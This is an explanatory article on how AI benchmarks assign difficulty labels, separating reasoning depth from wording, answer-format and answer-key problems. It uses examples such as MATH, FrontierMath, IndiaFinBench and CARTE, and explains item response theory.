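# Difficulty labels in AI benchmarks: separating reasoning from wording, and checking the labels with people

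## What a difficulty label says and what can make a question hard

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, uses GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model writes a short answer to each problem, and the answer is marked correct if it matches the key exactly.

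Many benchmarks grade their questions by difficulty. MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, has five levels; other benchmarks use the words easy, medium and hard, or a number on a continuous scale. If a model does well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones, the drop is evidence about its reasoning only if the hard questions are hard because of the reasoning they need. Readers usually assume that they are, but people and models can also fail a question because its grammar is tangled, it depends on a rare word, or the answer key is wrong.

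Most of the useful vocabulary comes from educational testing, where this problem arose decades earlier. An item is one question or task together with its answer key or automatic check. A difficulty label is the tier or number assigned to an item. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body, defines the construct as the "concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure". Construct-irrelevant difficulty is difficulty that comes from anything outside the construct. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 paper on what test scores mean, gives the example of a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. Poor readers and people with limited English then score lower than their knowledge warrants.

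Difficulty calibration means setting or correcting the labels so that they match evidence. Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" for something unrelated: whether a model that states 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's confidence in its answer from an item's difficulty for a population of solvers. A model can be very confident about an item that most other models fail.

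### Hard for whom

How difficult a question is depends on who answers it. In an international mathematics test of the 1990s, pupils had to subtract 2369 from 6000 in one question and write a fraction larger than 2/7 in another. In Scotland, 75% got the subtraction right and 76% the fraction, compared with 59% and 79% in England. The questions and the mental operations they required were identical in both countries. Pollitt, Ahmed and Crisp (2007), in *The Demands of Examination Syllabuses and Question Papers*, think the likely reason for the different results is that schools in the two countries taught the topic differently and at different times. They therefore distinguish difficulty, which is how successful a particular group was on a question, from demands, which are the mental processes that a typical student presumably has to carry out.

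Scheuneman and Steinhaus (1987), in *A Theoretical Framework for the Study of Item Difficulty and Discrimination*, likewise treat difficulty as depending on both what the item demands and what the test-taker brings to it. They add that two people may reach the same answer by different strategies, one of which may be much harder than the other.

The same applies to AI models. Bao and colleagues measure an item's difficulty as the share of a chosen group, the reference panel, that gets it wrong. Their panel was eight open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. One of their mathematics items scored 0.75 because six of the eight models failed it. With eight stronger models in the panel, the score would probably be lower, even though the item would be the same. "Hard" therefore means hard for a particular group of people or models, and a pass rate, the share of attempts on an item that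 succeed, means little without knowing who or what made the attempts.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Pollitt and colleagues describe an earlier study of five Scottish examinations that sorted difficulty by whether it came from the concept, the mental process or the way the question was asked. A longer list of sources is more useful for benchmarks, because answer formats and answer keys also cause problems.

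- Reasoning depth: the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. To find Dan's age you need Cara's, and to find Cara's you need Ben's.
- Work: the total number of steps, whether or not they depend on each other. A shopping bill with thirty lines is long, but no line is hard.
- Specialist knowledge: "Which enzyme unwinds DNA?" leaves nothing to work out, and a person who never learned the answer is stuck.
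- Wording difficulty: the demand made by grammar, vocabulary, length and phrasing, as when "Which statement is not untrue?" replaces "Which statement is true?"
- Answer format: a solver finds the right number but leaves out a bracket in the data format that the item asks for, and gets no mark.
- A faulty or ambiguous key: the key gives 54 as the product of 7 and 8, so everyone who answers 56 fails.

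Researchers at an English examination board ran experiments to measure how much different features of a question affect its difficulty. Fisher-Hoch and Hughes (1996), in *What Makes Mathematics Exam Questions Difficult?*, analysed 600 scripts from a mathematics exam for 16-year-olds and listed 19 suspected sources of difficulty. They call difficulty valid when it comes from the mathematics and the examiner intended it, and invalid when it comes from something like the question's language or setting. Fisher-Hoch, Hughes and Bramley (1997), in *What makes GCSE examination questions difficult?*, then rewrote questions to alter one suspected source at a time and tested the versions on about 50 pupils per paper. Changing the number of steps raised the share of correct answers by an average of 23 percentage points, and supplying a fact or formula that pupils would otherwise have to remember raised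 it by 17. Changes to dense presentation raised it by about 5 points, and changes to mathematical terms by less than 1.

The study doesn't show that wording hardly matters. Fisher-Hoch and colleagues warn against reading much into the sizes of the effects, and they rarely managed to change only one thing at a time. When they asked for the 10th term of a sequence instead of the 25th, to shorten the work, they also added a table to help with the next part of the question.

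Some of the better evidence on how steps affect difficulty for language models comes from Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*. They estimated the difficulty of GSM8K items from the answers of 5,000 models, using item response theory, which estimates item difficulty and test-taker ability together. A language model then compared hard items with easy ones and proposed explanations, which the researchers checked on other items. The leading explanation was the need to keep track of intermediate results that are used in later calculations. About half the items fit this description, and on average they were 1.5 units harder on the difficulty scale, which would lower a model's chance of success from 50% to about 18%.

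Cui and colleagues also edited items to make them harder. In one, a shopper who had bought three kinds of clothing now bought four, which adds work without lengthening the chain of dependent steps. Across all the edits meant to make GSM8K items harder, mean accuracy fell from 45% to 30%. That average includes both edits like this one and edits that lengthen the chain, so it doesn't show how much each kind contributed to the drop.

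Wording can affect models' answers too. Bao and colleagues show one algebra item that a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered correctly in its original wording. They also gave it seven versions with the same mathematical content, including one in Chinese, one as a dialogue and one with the answer choices in a table. The model got two right and three wrong, and its other two responses contained no answer that the software could extract. This single example doesn't show how often such failures happen. *BenchMarker* (2026) has broader but weaker evidence. In AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, multiple-choice items with at least two writing flaws had a higher estimated difficulty for models (0.24) than the rest (−0.25). The flawed items may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the flaws may not explain the gap.

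Answer formats and faulty answer keys can also make a question much harder to get marked correct. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require specific output formats that can themselves be hard for models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grading program that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". Among the explanations that Cui and colleagues tested on GSM8K, a flawed reference answer had the largest effect, 3.7 units, which is enough to lower a 50% chance of being marked correct to about 2%. Only 1% of the items fit that explanation, so the estimate is based on very few cases.

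Bad answer keys are concentrated among the items that look hardest. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 items from benchmarks that combine images and text. All 12 failed 695 of the items, and human checkers confirmed that 27.8% of these were defective. Yuan and colleagues call such items "pseudo-hard". *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports corrections to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Correcting items whose problem or answer had been wrong raised eight leading models' accuracy on those items by 30 to 40 points.

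Of these sources, a wrong answer key is construct-irrelevant in any test. Whether the others are depends on what the test is meant to measure. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of a broader "mathematical power". Specialist knowledge belongs in a medical licensing exam but not in a test of pure deduction, and hard wording is fair in a reading test.

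### One question in four versions

Depth and wording can vary independently, as the following question about marbles shows.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Shallow and plain | Ana has 12 marbles. Ben has 3 fewer than Ana. Cara has twice as many as Ana. Dan has 5 more than Ana. How many marbles do the four children have altogether? |
| Shallow and convoluted | Where Ana is the possessor of 12 marbles, and Ben of a quantity deficient by 3 relative to that in Ana's possession, and Cara of a quantity double that in Ana's possession, and Dan of a quantity exceeding by 5 that in Ana's possession, what is the aggregate of the quantities of which the four children are severally the possessors? |
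| Deep and plain | Ana has 12 marbles. Ben has 3 fewer than Ana. Cara has twice as many as Ben. Dan has 5 more than Cara. How many marbles do the four children have altogether? |
| Deep and convoluted | Where Ana is the possessor of 12 marbles, and Ben of a quantity deficient by 3 relative to that in Ana's possession, and Cara of a quantity double that in Ben's possession, and Dan of a quantity exceeding by 5 that in Cara's possession, what is the aggregate of the quantities of which the four children are severally the possessors? |

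In both shallow versions, Ben has 12 − 3 = 9 marbles, Cara has 2 × 12 = 24 and Dan has 12 + 5 = 17, so the total is 12 + 9 + 24 + 17 = 62. Ben's, Cara's and Dan's numbers each depend only on Ana's, so a solver can work them out in any order. In both deep versions, Ben again has 9, but Cara has 2 × 9 = 18 and Dan has 18 + 5 = 23. The total is still 12 + 9 + 18 + 23 = 62, but a solver has to find Ben's number first, then Cara's, then Dan's.

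If the final addition counts as one step, all four versions take four steps in total. The longest chain of dependent steps is two in the shallow versions and four in the deep ones. A formal definition of depth has to specify what counts as a single step, which is a matter of choice. The text of the shallow and deep versions differs only in two names.

The convoluted wording uses 60 words in one sentence, where the plain wording uses 32 words in five. The numbers, the relations between the children and the order of the facts stay the same, so the steps and the answer do too. A readability formula, which scores text on features such as sentence length, would rate the convoluted versions as far harder to read but would score the shallow and deep versions almost the same.

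### Three claims behind one label

A person who marks an item "hard" may mean that it needs more reasoning (the reasoning claim), that people fail it more often (the human claim), or that models fail it more often (the model claim). Testing the reasoning claim requires an analysis of the steps to a solution, testing the human claim requires answers from a stated group of people, and testing the model claim requires answers from a stated group of models.

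The three are easy to confuse. *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (Jung and Jung, 2025) starts from the premise that tasks which require deeper thought from people should also be harder for models. It then defines difficulty as the number of steps in a model's written solution, and rightly presents the link between this count and conventional difficulty as a hypothesis to test. But a count of all the steps measures the amount of work, so it would give the shallow and deep marble questions the same score if the written solutions followed the arithmetic above.

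The limited evidence suggests that how demanding a question looks is a poor guide to how often people or models get it wrong. Bramley (2016), in *Investigating experts’ perceptions of examination question demand*, concludes that, outside some very restricted domains, the demands experts see in an exam question do not yet predict well how many candidates will fail it. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, studied the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice items across 57 subjects. Nine features of the question text, among them reasoning load, syntax and rare vocabulary, explained under 4% of the variation in difficulty. A neural network that read the whole item, including the answer options, explained only about 13%. Paquin and Jain argue that MMLU mostly tests recall of facts. These results are consistent with that, but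 the nine features could also have explained little because they measure reasoning poorly.

Evidence that a question is hard for people does not establish that it is hard for models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that the labels in MATH and in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, mainly reflect difficulty as people perceive it. Bao and colleagues compared human-derived labels with the failure rates of their eight models on two sets of competition mathematics and found rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.54, where 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also found that most human measures of difficulty correlate only weakly with difficulty for models.

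Anyone can check by hand that the deep versions of the marble questions need a longer chain of reasoning. Only testing people can show whether more of them fail the deep, plain version than the shallow, convoluted one, and models might show the opposite pattern. A benchmark that sets its tiers by failure rate could easily place the shallow, convoluted version among its hard items.

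## Labels given before anyone answers

Benchmark builders usually want difficulty labels before they have data on who gets each question right. They can use the level of the school year or competition a question came from, rely on an expert's judgement, estimate how long a skilled person would need, ask a language model to write a question at a particular level, or count the steps in the solution. The wording of a question can affect the label under any of these methods.

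### The level of the source

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collects 12,500 problems from American high-school contests and assigns their difficulty levels by following Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a training site for young mathematicians. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1. Problems from the AIME, an exam for top scorers in other contests, are level 5.

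MATH's difficulty levels are relative to each of its seven subjects. The easiest problems for people in a subject are level 1 and the hardest are level 5, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may be easier than a level 3 problem in precalculus. A model's accuracy on level 5 problems is therefore an average over seven different standards of difficulty.

A problem's place in a contest reflects how many contestants the organisers expect to solve it in the time allowed. A hard idea, a long story and an easily misread phrase all lower that number, and the level doesn't show which of them did. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 random problems to six university students, who got between 8 and 18 right. That gives a rough idea of how people do on MATH as a whole, but 20 problems are far too few to check five levels in seven subjects.

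MATH has long been too easy for models, but the AoPS ratings are still in use. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a set of olympiad problems, copies ratings between 0 and 10 from an AoPS page that rates competitions, and also uses a prompted language model to rate problems. The paper reports that the ratings, grouped by contest, closely matched the team's earlier ranking of contests, and cites this as support for its classification. But where a problem's rating was based on its contest, the match largely follows from how the rating was assigned.

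*Closing the Data Loop* (2026) applies the AoPS scale to problems that may never have appeared in a contest. A language model takes a problem as input and outputs one whole number from 1 to 10, with no explanation. Level 3, for example, corresponds to questions 21–25 of the AMC 10 or questions 4–6 of the AIME. The number is an estimate of where an organiser would have placed the problem, and convoluted wording could easily raise it.

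School grades can also serve as difficulty labels. For *CMATH*, Wei, Luan and colleagues (2023) collected about 1,700 word problems from Chinese workbooks and exams and labelled each with its grade, from 1 to 6. They wanted results that the general public could understand, such as a model's mark in a fourth-grade exam. They also recorded other features of the problems, most of which rise with the grade. "Digits" here means the length of the longest number in the problem or its answer.

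| Grade | Average length (characters) | Average steps | Average digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 35.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 42.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 48.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 52.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Every model that Wei and colleagues tested did worse as the grade rose. Higher-grade problems have more steps, larger numbers, longer texts and more advanced topics, and any of these could explain the drop. Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy against steps and against digits, and judged from the slopes that steps matter more. But they looked at one measure at a time, so part of the apparent effect of steps may come from length or something else that changes with grade.

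Individual problems may not follow the averages either. One sample problem for grade 3 takes a single step, adding the price of a pair of gloves to the price of a hat, while a grade 2 problem about passengers getting on and off a bus takes two. The grade 3 problem may come later because its prices have decimals. A grade also partly reflects when a school system teaches a topic, and the Scottish and English results on subtraction and fractions suggest how much that can matter.

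### An expert's judgement

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, written and vetted by mathematicians for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Since an update in June 2026, Tiers 1 to 3 have contained 295 problems and Tier 4 has contained 43. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days.

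When FrontierMath launched in 2024, its builders described a finer rating scheme, with separate ratings for the background knowledge a problem needs, the hours an expert would take to find the key idea, and the hours needed to carry it out. A tier alone doesn't show which of these makes a FrontierMath problem hard, and it could be any of them. On his blog vEnhance, the olympiad coach Evan Chen contrasts FrontierMath with olympiad problems, which require insight but avoid heavy computation and specialist knowledge. FrontierMath's builders also look for insight, but they allow heavy computation and specialist knowledge because they assume the solver has a computer and reference texts.

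Experts can also misjudge how clear a problem is, because they already know what they meant. *Don't over update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated. The problem's author confirmed that one formula was wrong and has since had it fixed. In the June 2026 update, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more. The changes affected 43% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4. Problems in the top tier were therefore not more likely to have an error, although Epoch AI removed a larger share of them.

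Models once scored lower on the tier labelled hardest, as expected. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4 in the uncorrected version. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 reached 87% and 88%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Tier 4 has so few problems that one answer changes the score by more than two points, so the two scores are effectively equal. When a model solves nearly every problem, its scores can differ little between tiers however they are labelled, so this result is only weak evidence against the experts' judgement of what is hard for mathematicians.

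Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a companion set of unsolved problems whose four tiers look like difficulty labels but rank how significant a solution would be. The lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", requires that someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and that at least two independent teams have worked on it. A solution to a problem in the highest tier, "Breakthrough", would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. These tiers don't measure difficulty, because an important problem can have a simple solution that everyone overlooked.

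### An estimate of time

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Experienced developers read each task and estimated how long an engineer would need to work out and write the solution: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. They estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks would take more than an hour, and that three of those would take more than four.

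These times are estimates, since nobody timed an engineer doing the work. They also don't separate difficult reasoning from the amount of work. An engineer may spend an hour on one difficult chain of reasoning or on making the same small change in thirty files. A vague bug report also takes longer to understand, which can push a simple fix into a higher band. OpenAI tried to limit this by asking the developers to assume that the task had no defects when estimating the time. The developers rated the clarity of the description and the fairness of the tests separately, and OpenAI dropped tasks that were rated badly on either.

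That screening didn't catch everything. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because many of the tasks its models still failed had faulty tests and because models had seen some of the solutions in training. Both problems make the time bands a weaker guide to model performance. A model can fail a 15-minute task because the test rejects a correct fix, or pass a four-hour task because it has memorised the answer.

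### A level requested from the model that writes the item

Builders who generate questions with a language model can ask it for easy or hard ones. *Bidirectional Curriculum Generation* (2026) does something similar to produce mathematics problems for training, not for a benchmark. One prompt tells a model to make an existing problem harder, and another tells it to make the problem easier. A separate prompt tells a model to act as an experienced olympiad coach and rate problems from 1 (beginner) to 10 (olympiad level), with worked examples at levels 1, 5 and 10.

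The request sets the label without specifying what should make the question difficult. If asked for a harder version of the shallow, plain marble question, a model could return the deep, plain version or the shallow, convoluted one, and both would be labelled "hard". It could also add a fifth child, which would add work but not necessarily depth. A rating from a second prompt is a weak check, because the rater may respond to the same surface features that the writer added. It is safer to ask for a specific change, such as one more dependent step, and then work through the solution to confirm that the new problem has it.

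### A count of steps

Counting steps is more objective than asking an expert for an opinion, at least for simple problems. Wei and colleagues counted the steps in every CMATH problem by hand and say that annotators easily agreed on most of them. The exception they give is a problem about a box of crickets with 6 legs and spiders with 8 legs, 66 legs altogether, which asks for the number of crickets. They count five steps, but the number depends on the method. The problem also has two possible answers. The key gives 3 crickets, which leaves 6 spiders, but 7 crickets and 3 spiders also have 66 legs. A solver who notices both possibilities needs more than five steps and may still be marked wrong.

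*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) provides a much larger test of step-count labels. Its benchmark, IndiaFinBench, has 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, each with the text needed to answer it, so a model doesn't have to remember the rules. One specialist wrote all the questions and labelled them by the number of reasoning steps. The 160 easy items need one step of extraction, the 182 medium items need a calculation or reasoning over several clauses, and the 64 hard items span several regulations or need complex arithmetic.

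The definitions already include more than reasoning depth. The number of clauses is partly a matter of grammar, and arithmetic can be long without being deep. Pall then ran twelve models and scored their answers by matching them to the key:

| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 72.5 | 68.8 | Steady fall |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5 | 89.0 | 84.4 | Steady fall |
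| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4 | 76.4 | 73.4 | Steady fall |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.0 | 79.7 | 73.4 | Best on medium |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.2 | 79.7 | 78.1 | Best on medium |
| Mistral-7B | 74.4 | 76.9 | 76.6 | Best on medium |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | Best on medium |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.9 | 87.9 | 87.5 | Best on medium |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5 | 74.7 | 81.2 | Worst on medium |
| Kimi K2 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 82.8 | Worst on medium |
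| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 82.5 | 81.9 | 89.1 | Worst on medium |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4 | 85.2 | 90.6 | Steady rise |

Averaged over twelve models, accuracy was 80.1% on easy items, 80.2% on medium items and 80.1% on hard items. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro became steadily less accurate from easy to hard, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the most, by 14.4 points. Seven of the twelve did better on the hard items than on the easy ones.

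Pall concludes that the problem is with the label, not the models. In Pall's account, the hard items tend to state explicitly how one regulation amends another, so a model can follow the chain of amendments. The medium items more often depend on a single subtle qualifying clause, which Pall considers closer to ambiguity than to reasoning depth. If so, the wording made the medium items harder than their step count suggests. This explanation is plausible but was made after the fact. Rewriting the qualifying clauses more plainly and running the models again would test it.

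### Could IndiaFinBench have missed a real difference?

Small tiers make single-model results unreliable. With 64 hard items, the gap between easy and hard for one model is uncertain by about plus or minus 12 points. If the labels meant nothing, roughly one model in six, or two out of twelve, would show a steady fall by luck. The average over all the models is more reliable, though the improvement is limited because they all answered the same 64 hard items. A rough calculation from Pall's figures puts the uncertainty in the average gap at about 7 points, or somewhat more because many items come from the same documents. A real fall of 15 points would very probably have been noticeable in the average, but one of 5 points could have been missed.

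A ceiling effect could also hide a difference. All twelve models answered 143 of the items correctly and all twelve failed another 5, so 148 items, or 36.5% of the benchmark, don't separate any of the models. Pall measures how well an item separates the models by counting the pairs in which one model gets it right and the other gets it wrong. An item that six of the twelve answer correctly separates 36 of the 66 possible pairs. The 134 items that four to nine models got right account for 69% of all separations.

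Still, the models failed about a fifth of the items under this scoring, and their accuracy varied widely by type of task, averaging 84% on questions about what a regulation says and 67% on numerical questions. If the step labels had mattered as much as the type of task, a similar gap would probably have appeared between the averages for each label.

The mix of tasks in each tier may also affect how hard the tier looks. In 62 items, the model has to decide whether two passages contradict each other, and the right answer is "no" in 53 of them. A model that always answers "no" would score 85.5% on these items. If many of them are in the hard tier, they could make its reasoning look easier than it is. Comparing the tiers within each type of task would show whether this happened.

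The scoring is the most serious problem. Pall had a small language model, phi4-mini, review the answers to every type of question except the contradiction items. It accepted between 80% and 94% of the answers that strict string matching had rejected, depending on the model under test. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 76.1% and tenth place under strict scoring to 94.8% and first place under phi4-mini's review. Pall therefore calls Gemini's fall across the tiers an artefact of the scoring, so the results that had seemed to support the labels most strongly offer little support for them.

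The same doubt applies to the models whose scores didn't fall, since most of their apparent errors may also be differences in format. Switching to the more lenient scoring doesn't resolve this doubt. Phi4-mini makes mistakes too. It disagreed with another AI reviewer on 174 answers, and Pall agreed with phi4-mini on only 43% of them. And if an answer counts as right whenever either method accepts it, each model has only 8 to 24 errors left in all 406 items. Spread evenly, that would be about one to four errors in the hard tier, which is too few to compare it with the other tiers.

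Pall's results therefore count against using these labels to predict strict scores, but they can't show whether the hard items need deeper reasoning. The single human test-taker provides little evidence on that question. This adult, who had a university education but no background in finance or law, answered 60 medium and hard items and got 48 right (80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 88%). Five of the models did better on the same items and seven did worse, but none of the differences was statistically significant after Pall corrected for twelve comparisons. The set included no easy items, so the result can't show whether people find easy items easier.

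This person did worst on the numerical questions, with 9 out of 16 correct, as did the models. Pall takes this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the reasoning and not in how models are scored. But the same string matching was used to score the person's answers. In a separate check, a second annotator answered 44 numerical items, and the scorer rejected eight of the answers, all equivalent to the key.

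### Why builders use these labels anyway

The obvious reason to label questions in advance is that it takes less work. Copying a level from a contest takes almost no effort, and one specialist can count steps while writing the questions. Estimating difficulty from answers requires many people or models to attempt every item, which is slow when a single problem can take an expert several days, as in FrontierMath. Unsolved problems can't be ranked from answers at all because they all have a pass rate of zero, so their order has to come from a judgement made in advance.

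Labels assigned before any model runs also help while a benchmark is being built. A builder who notices that most items need only one step can write items that need more steps before spending money on testing. The choice of items then doesn't depend on which models are available at the time.

These labels also stay the same as models improve, which makes progress easier to follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of that tier. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the corrected version. The corrections account for some of the last rise, but the tier still refers to research-level mathematics. If "hard" had meant "most models fail it", many of these problems would have lost the label.

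Finally, a label assigned in advance can prove wrong. If Pall had sorted the 406 items by how many of the twelve models failed them, average accuracy would necessarily have fallen from easy to hard. Pall based the labels on a step count instead, and accuracy stayed flat across them, which revealed a problem with the labels, the scoring or both. Pall left the labels unchanged because the mismatch may help to explain what makes regulatory text hard.

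## Difficulty estimated from right and wrong answers

The most direct evidence of an item's difficulty comes from having people or models try it. Benchmark builders can sort items into tiers by pass rate, or apply item response theory (IRT) to the full table of right and wrong answers, as Cui and colleagues did for GSM8K. Neither method identifies what makes an item hard.

### Sorting items by pass rate

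*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used pass rates to label the difficulty of multiple-choice questions about the regions of France. A language model wrote the questions from French documents on subjects such as local history, dialects and farming. For the calibration, 32 open-weight models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters each answered every question once.

| Share of panel correct | Models correct | Label | Questions before review | Questions after review |
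|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 26–32 | Easy | 808 | 808 |
| 40–80% | 13–25 | Medium | 1,393 | 1,387 |
| 10–40% | 4–12 | Hard | 782 | 937 |
| Under 10% | 0–3 | Suspiciously hard | 190 | – |

A pass rate under 10% is strange for a multiple-choice question. Each CARTE question has four possible answers and an "I don't know" option, so if all 32 models guessed among the four answers, about eight would be right. When three or fewer are right, the models probably share a mistaken belief or the answer key is wrong.

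Almeida Carneiro and colleagues therefore sent the 190 suspiciously hard questions to human reviewers, who researched the answers and rejected 41 questions, typically because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. The other 149 joined the hard tier, as did six questions that had been medium. The reviewers rejected 22% of the questions, about three times the 7% that reviewers had judged incorrect in an earlier sample of 1,092, so a very low pass rate helps find bad questions. The review established that the remaining questions had a defensible answer, but it didn't test whether people find them hard.

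The tiers are also less exact than they look in the table. With 32 models, a pass rate near the 40% cut-off is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way, so many questions near a boundary would change tier with a different sample of similar models. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this figure treats the models as independent and the panel includes three versions of Mistral 7B. Two other models score close to chance but count as much as the best one.

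Results from stronger models show that the difficulty labels depend on which models are in the panel. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was not in the panel, and it answered 88.8% of the hard questions correctly, slightly more than the 87.7% that the best panel model scored on the medium questions. An earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have helped Gemini 3.8 Flash. But GLM-5.3, from a different developer, scored 68.5% on the hard questions, while no panel model exceeded 38% under the same conditions.

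### Separating the item from the panel

Item response theory tries to remove the panel's ability from the estimate of difficulty. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every solver an ability and every item a difficulty on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A solver whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above, and falls to 27% when it is one unit below.

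Suppose an item has difficulty 1. In a weak panel, half the solvers have ability 0 and half have ability 1, so their chances of answering correctly are 27% and 50%, and the expected pass rate is about 38%. In a strong panel, half have ability 2 and half have ability 3, so their chances are 73% and 88%, and the expected pass rate is about 81%. Under CARTE's cut-offs, the same item is hard for the weak panel and easy for the strong one. The table adds an item of difficulty 0 and the difficulties an analyst would estimate from each panel alone after setting that panel's mean ability to zero.

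| True difficulty | Pass rate, weak panel | Pass rate, strong panel | Estimate, weak panel alone | Estimate, strong panel alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 81% | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 62% | 92% | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The pass rates of the two items differ by more than 20 points in the weak panel and by only 11 in the strong one, but their estimated difficulties differ by exactly 1 in both. If the Rasch model holds, the difference in difficulty between two items doesn't depend on who answers them.

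A solver's odds of success on an item, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal exp(ability − difficulty). If two items are one unit apart in difficulty, dividing the odds on the harder item by the odds on the easier one cancels the ability and leaves exp(−1), or about 0.37. So among solvers of any ability who get exactly one of the two items right, about 27% get the harder one and 73% the easier one. An analyst can reverse this calculation to estimate the gap in difficulty from the answers. If 27 of 100 such solvers got the harder item right, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

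Ranking AI models by total score already relies on something close to the Rasch model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* proves that the Rasch model must hold if the total score captures everything the answers reveal about ability. The proof assumes that, for a solver of known ability, success on one item gives no information about success on another. Two questions about the same passage can break this assumption, because a solver who misreads the passage may fail both.

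### Discrimination, guessing and fitting

The Rasch model treats all items as equally good at telling strong solvers from weak ones. The two-parameter model drops that restriction by giving each item a discrimination as well as a difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose two items both have difficulty 1, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. A solver's chance of answering the first correctly rises from 12% at ability 0 to 88% at ability 2. For the second, the chance rises only from 38% to 62%, so a correct answer gives much less information about ability.

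In this model, an item's difficulty is the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If items differ in discrimination, the one with the lower difficulty isn't necessarily easier for every solver. For example, a solver of ability 0 has a 38% chance on an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 0.5, but only a 27% chance on one with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. At ability 2, the chances are 62% and 95% respectively.

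Multiple-choice items need a further correction because a solver who knows nothing can still guess. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, add a guessing probability to the Rasch model:

P(correct) = guess + (1 − guess) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

If an item has four options and a guessing probability of 25%, a solver's chance of answering correctly never falls below 25%, and it is 62.5% when the solver's ability equals the item's difficulty.

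All these models use a table with a row for each solver, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for right or wrong. Fitting a model means searching for the abilities and item parameters that make the table most probable. A program starts with rough values, calculates the probability of each recorded answer, and multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole table. It then adjusts the values until it can't raise the likelihood further. For example, if a strong model fails an item that weak models pass, lowering that item's discrimination makes the strong model's failure more probable.

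In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter model separately for each of six benchmarks, using the answers of 102 language models. They used a Bayesian version of the procedure, which starts with assumptions about plausible parameter values. They then kept the item parameters fixed, so they could estimate a new model's ability from its answers to a small selection of items.

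### Putting two panels on one scale

The zero point of an IRT scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the probabilities of a correct answer stay the same. Software often sets zero at the panel's mean ability. This is why the strong panel's difficulty estimates in the table above are 2 units lower than the weak panel's for the same two items.

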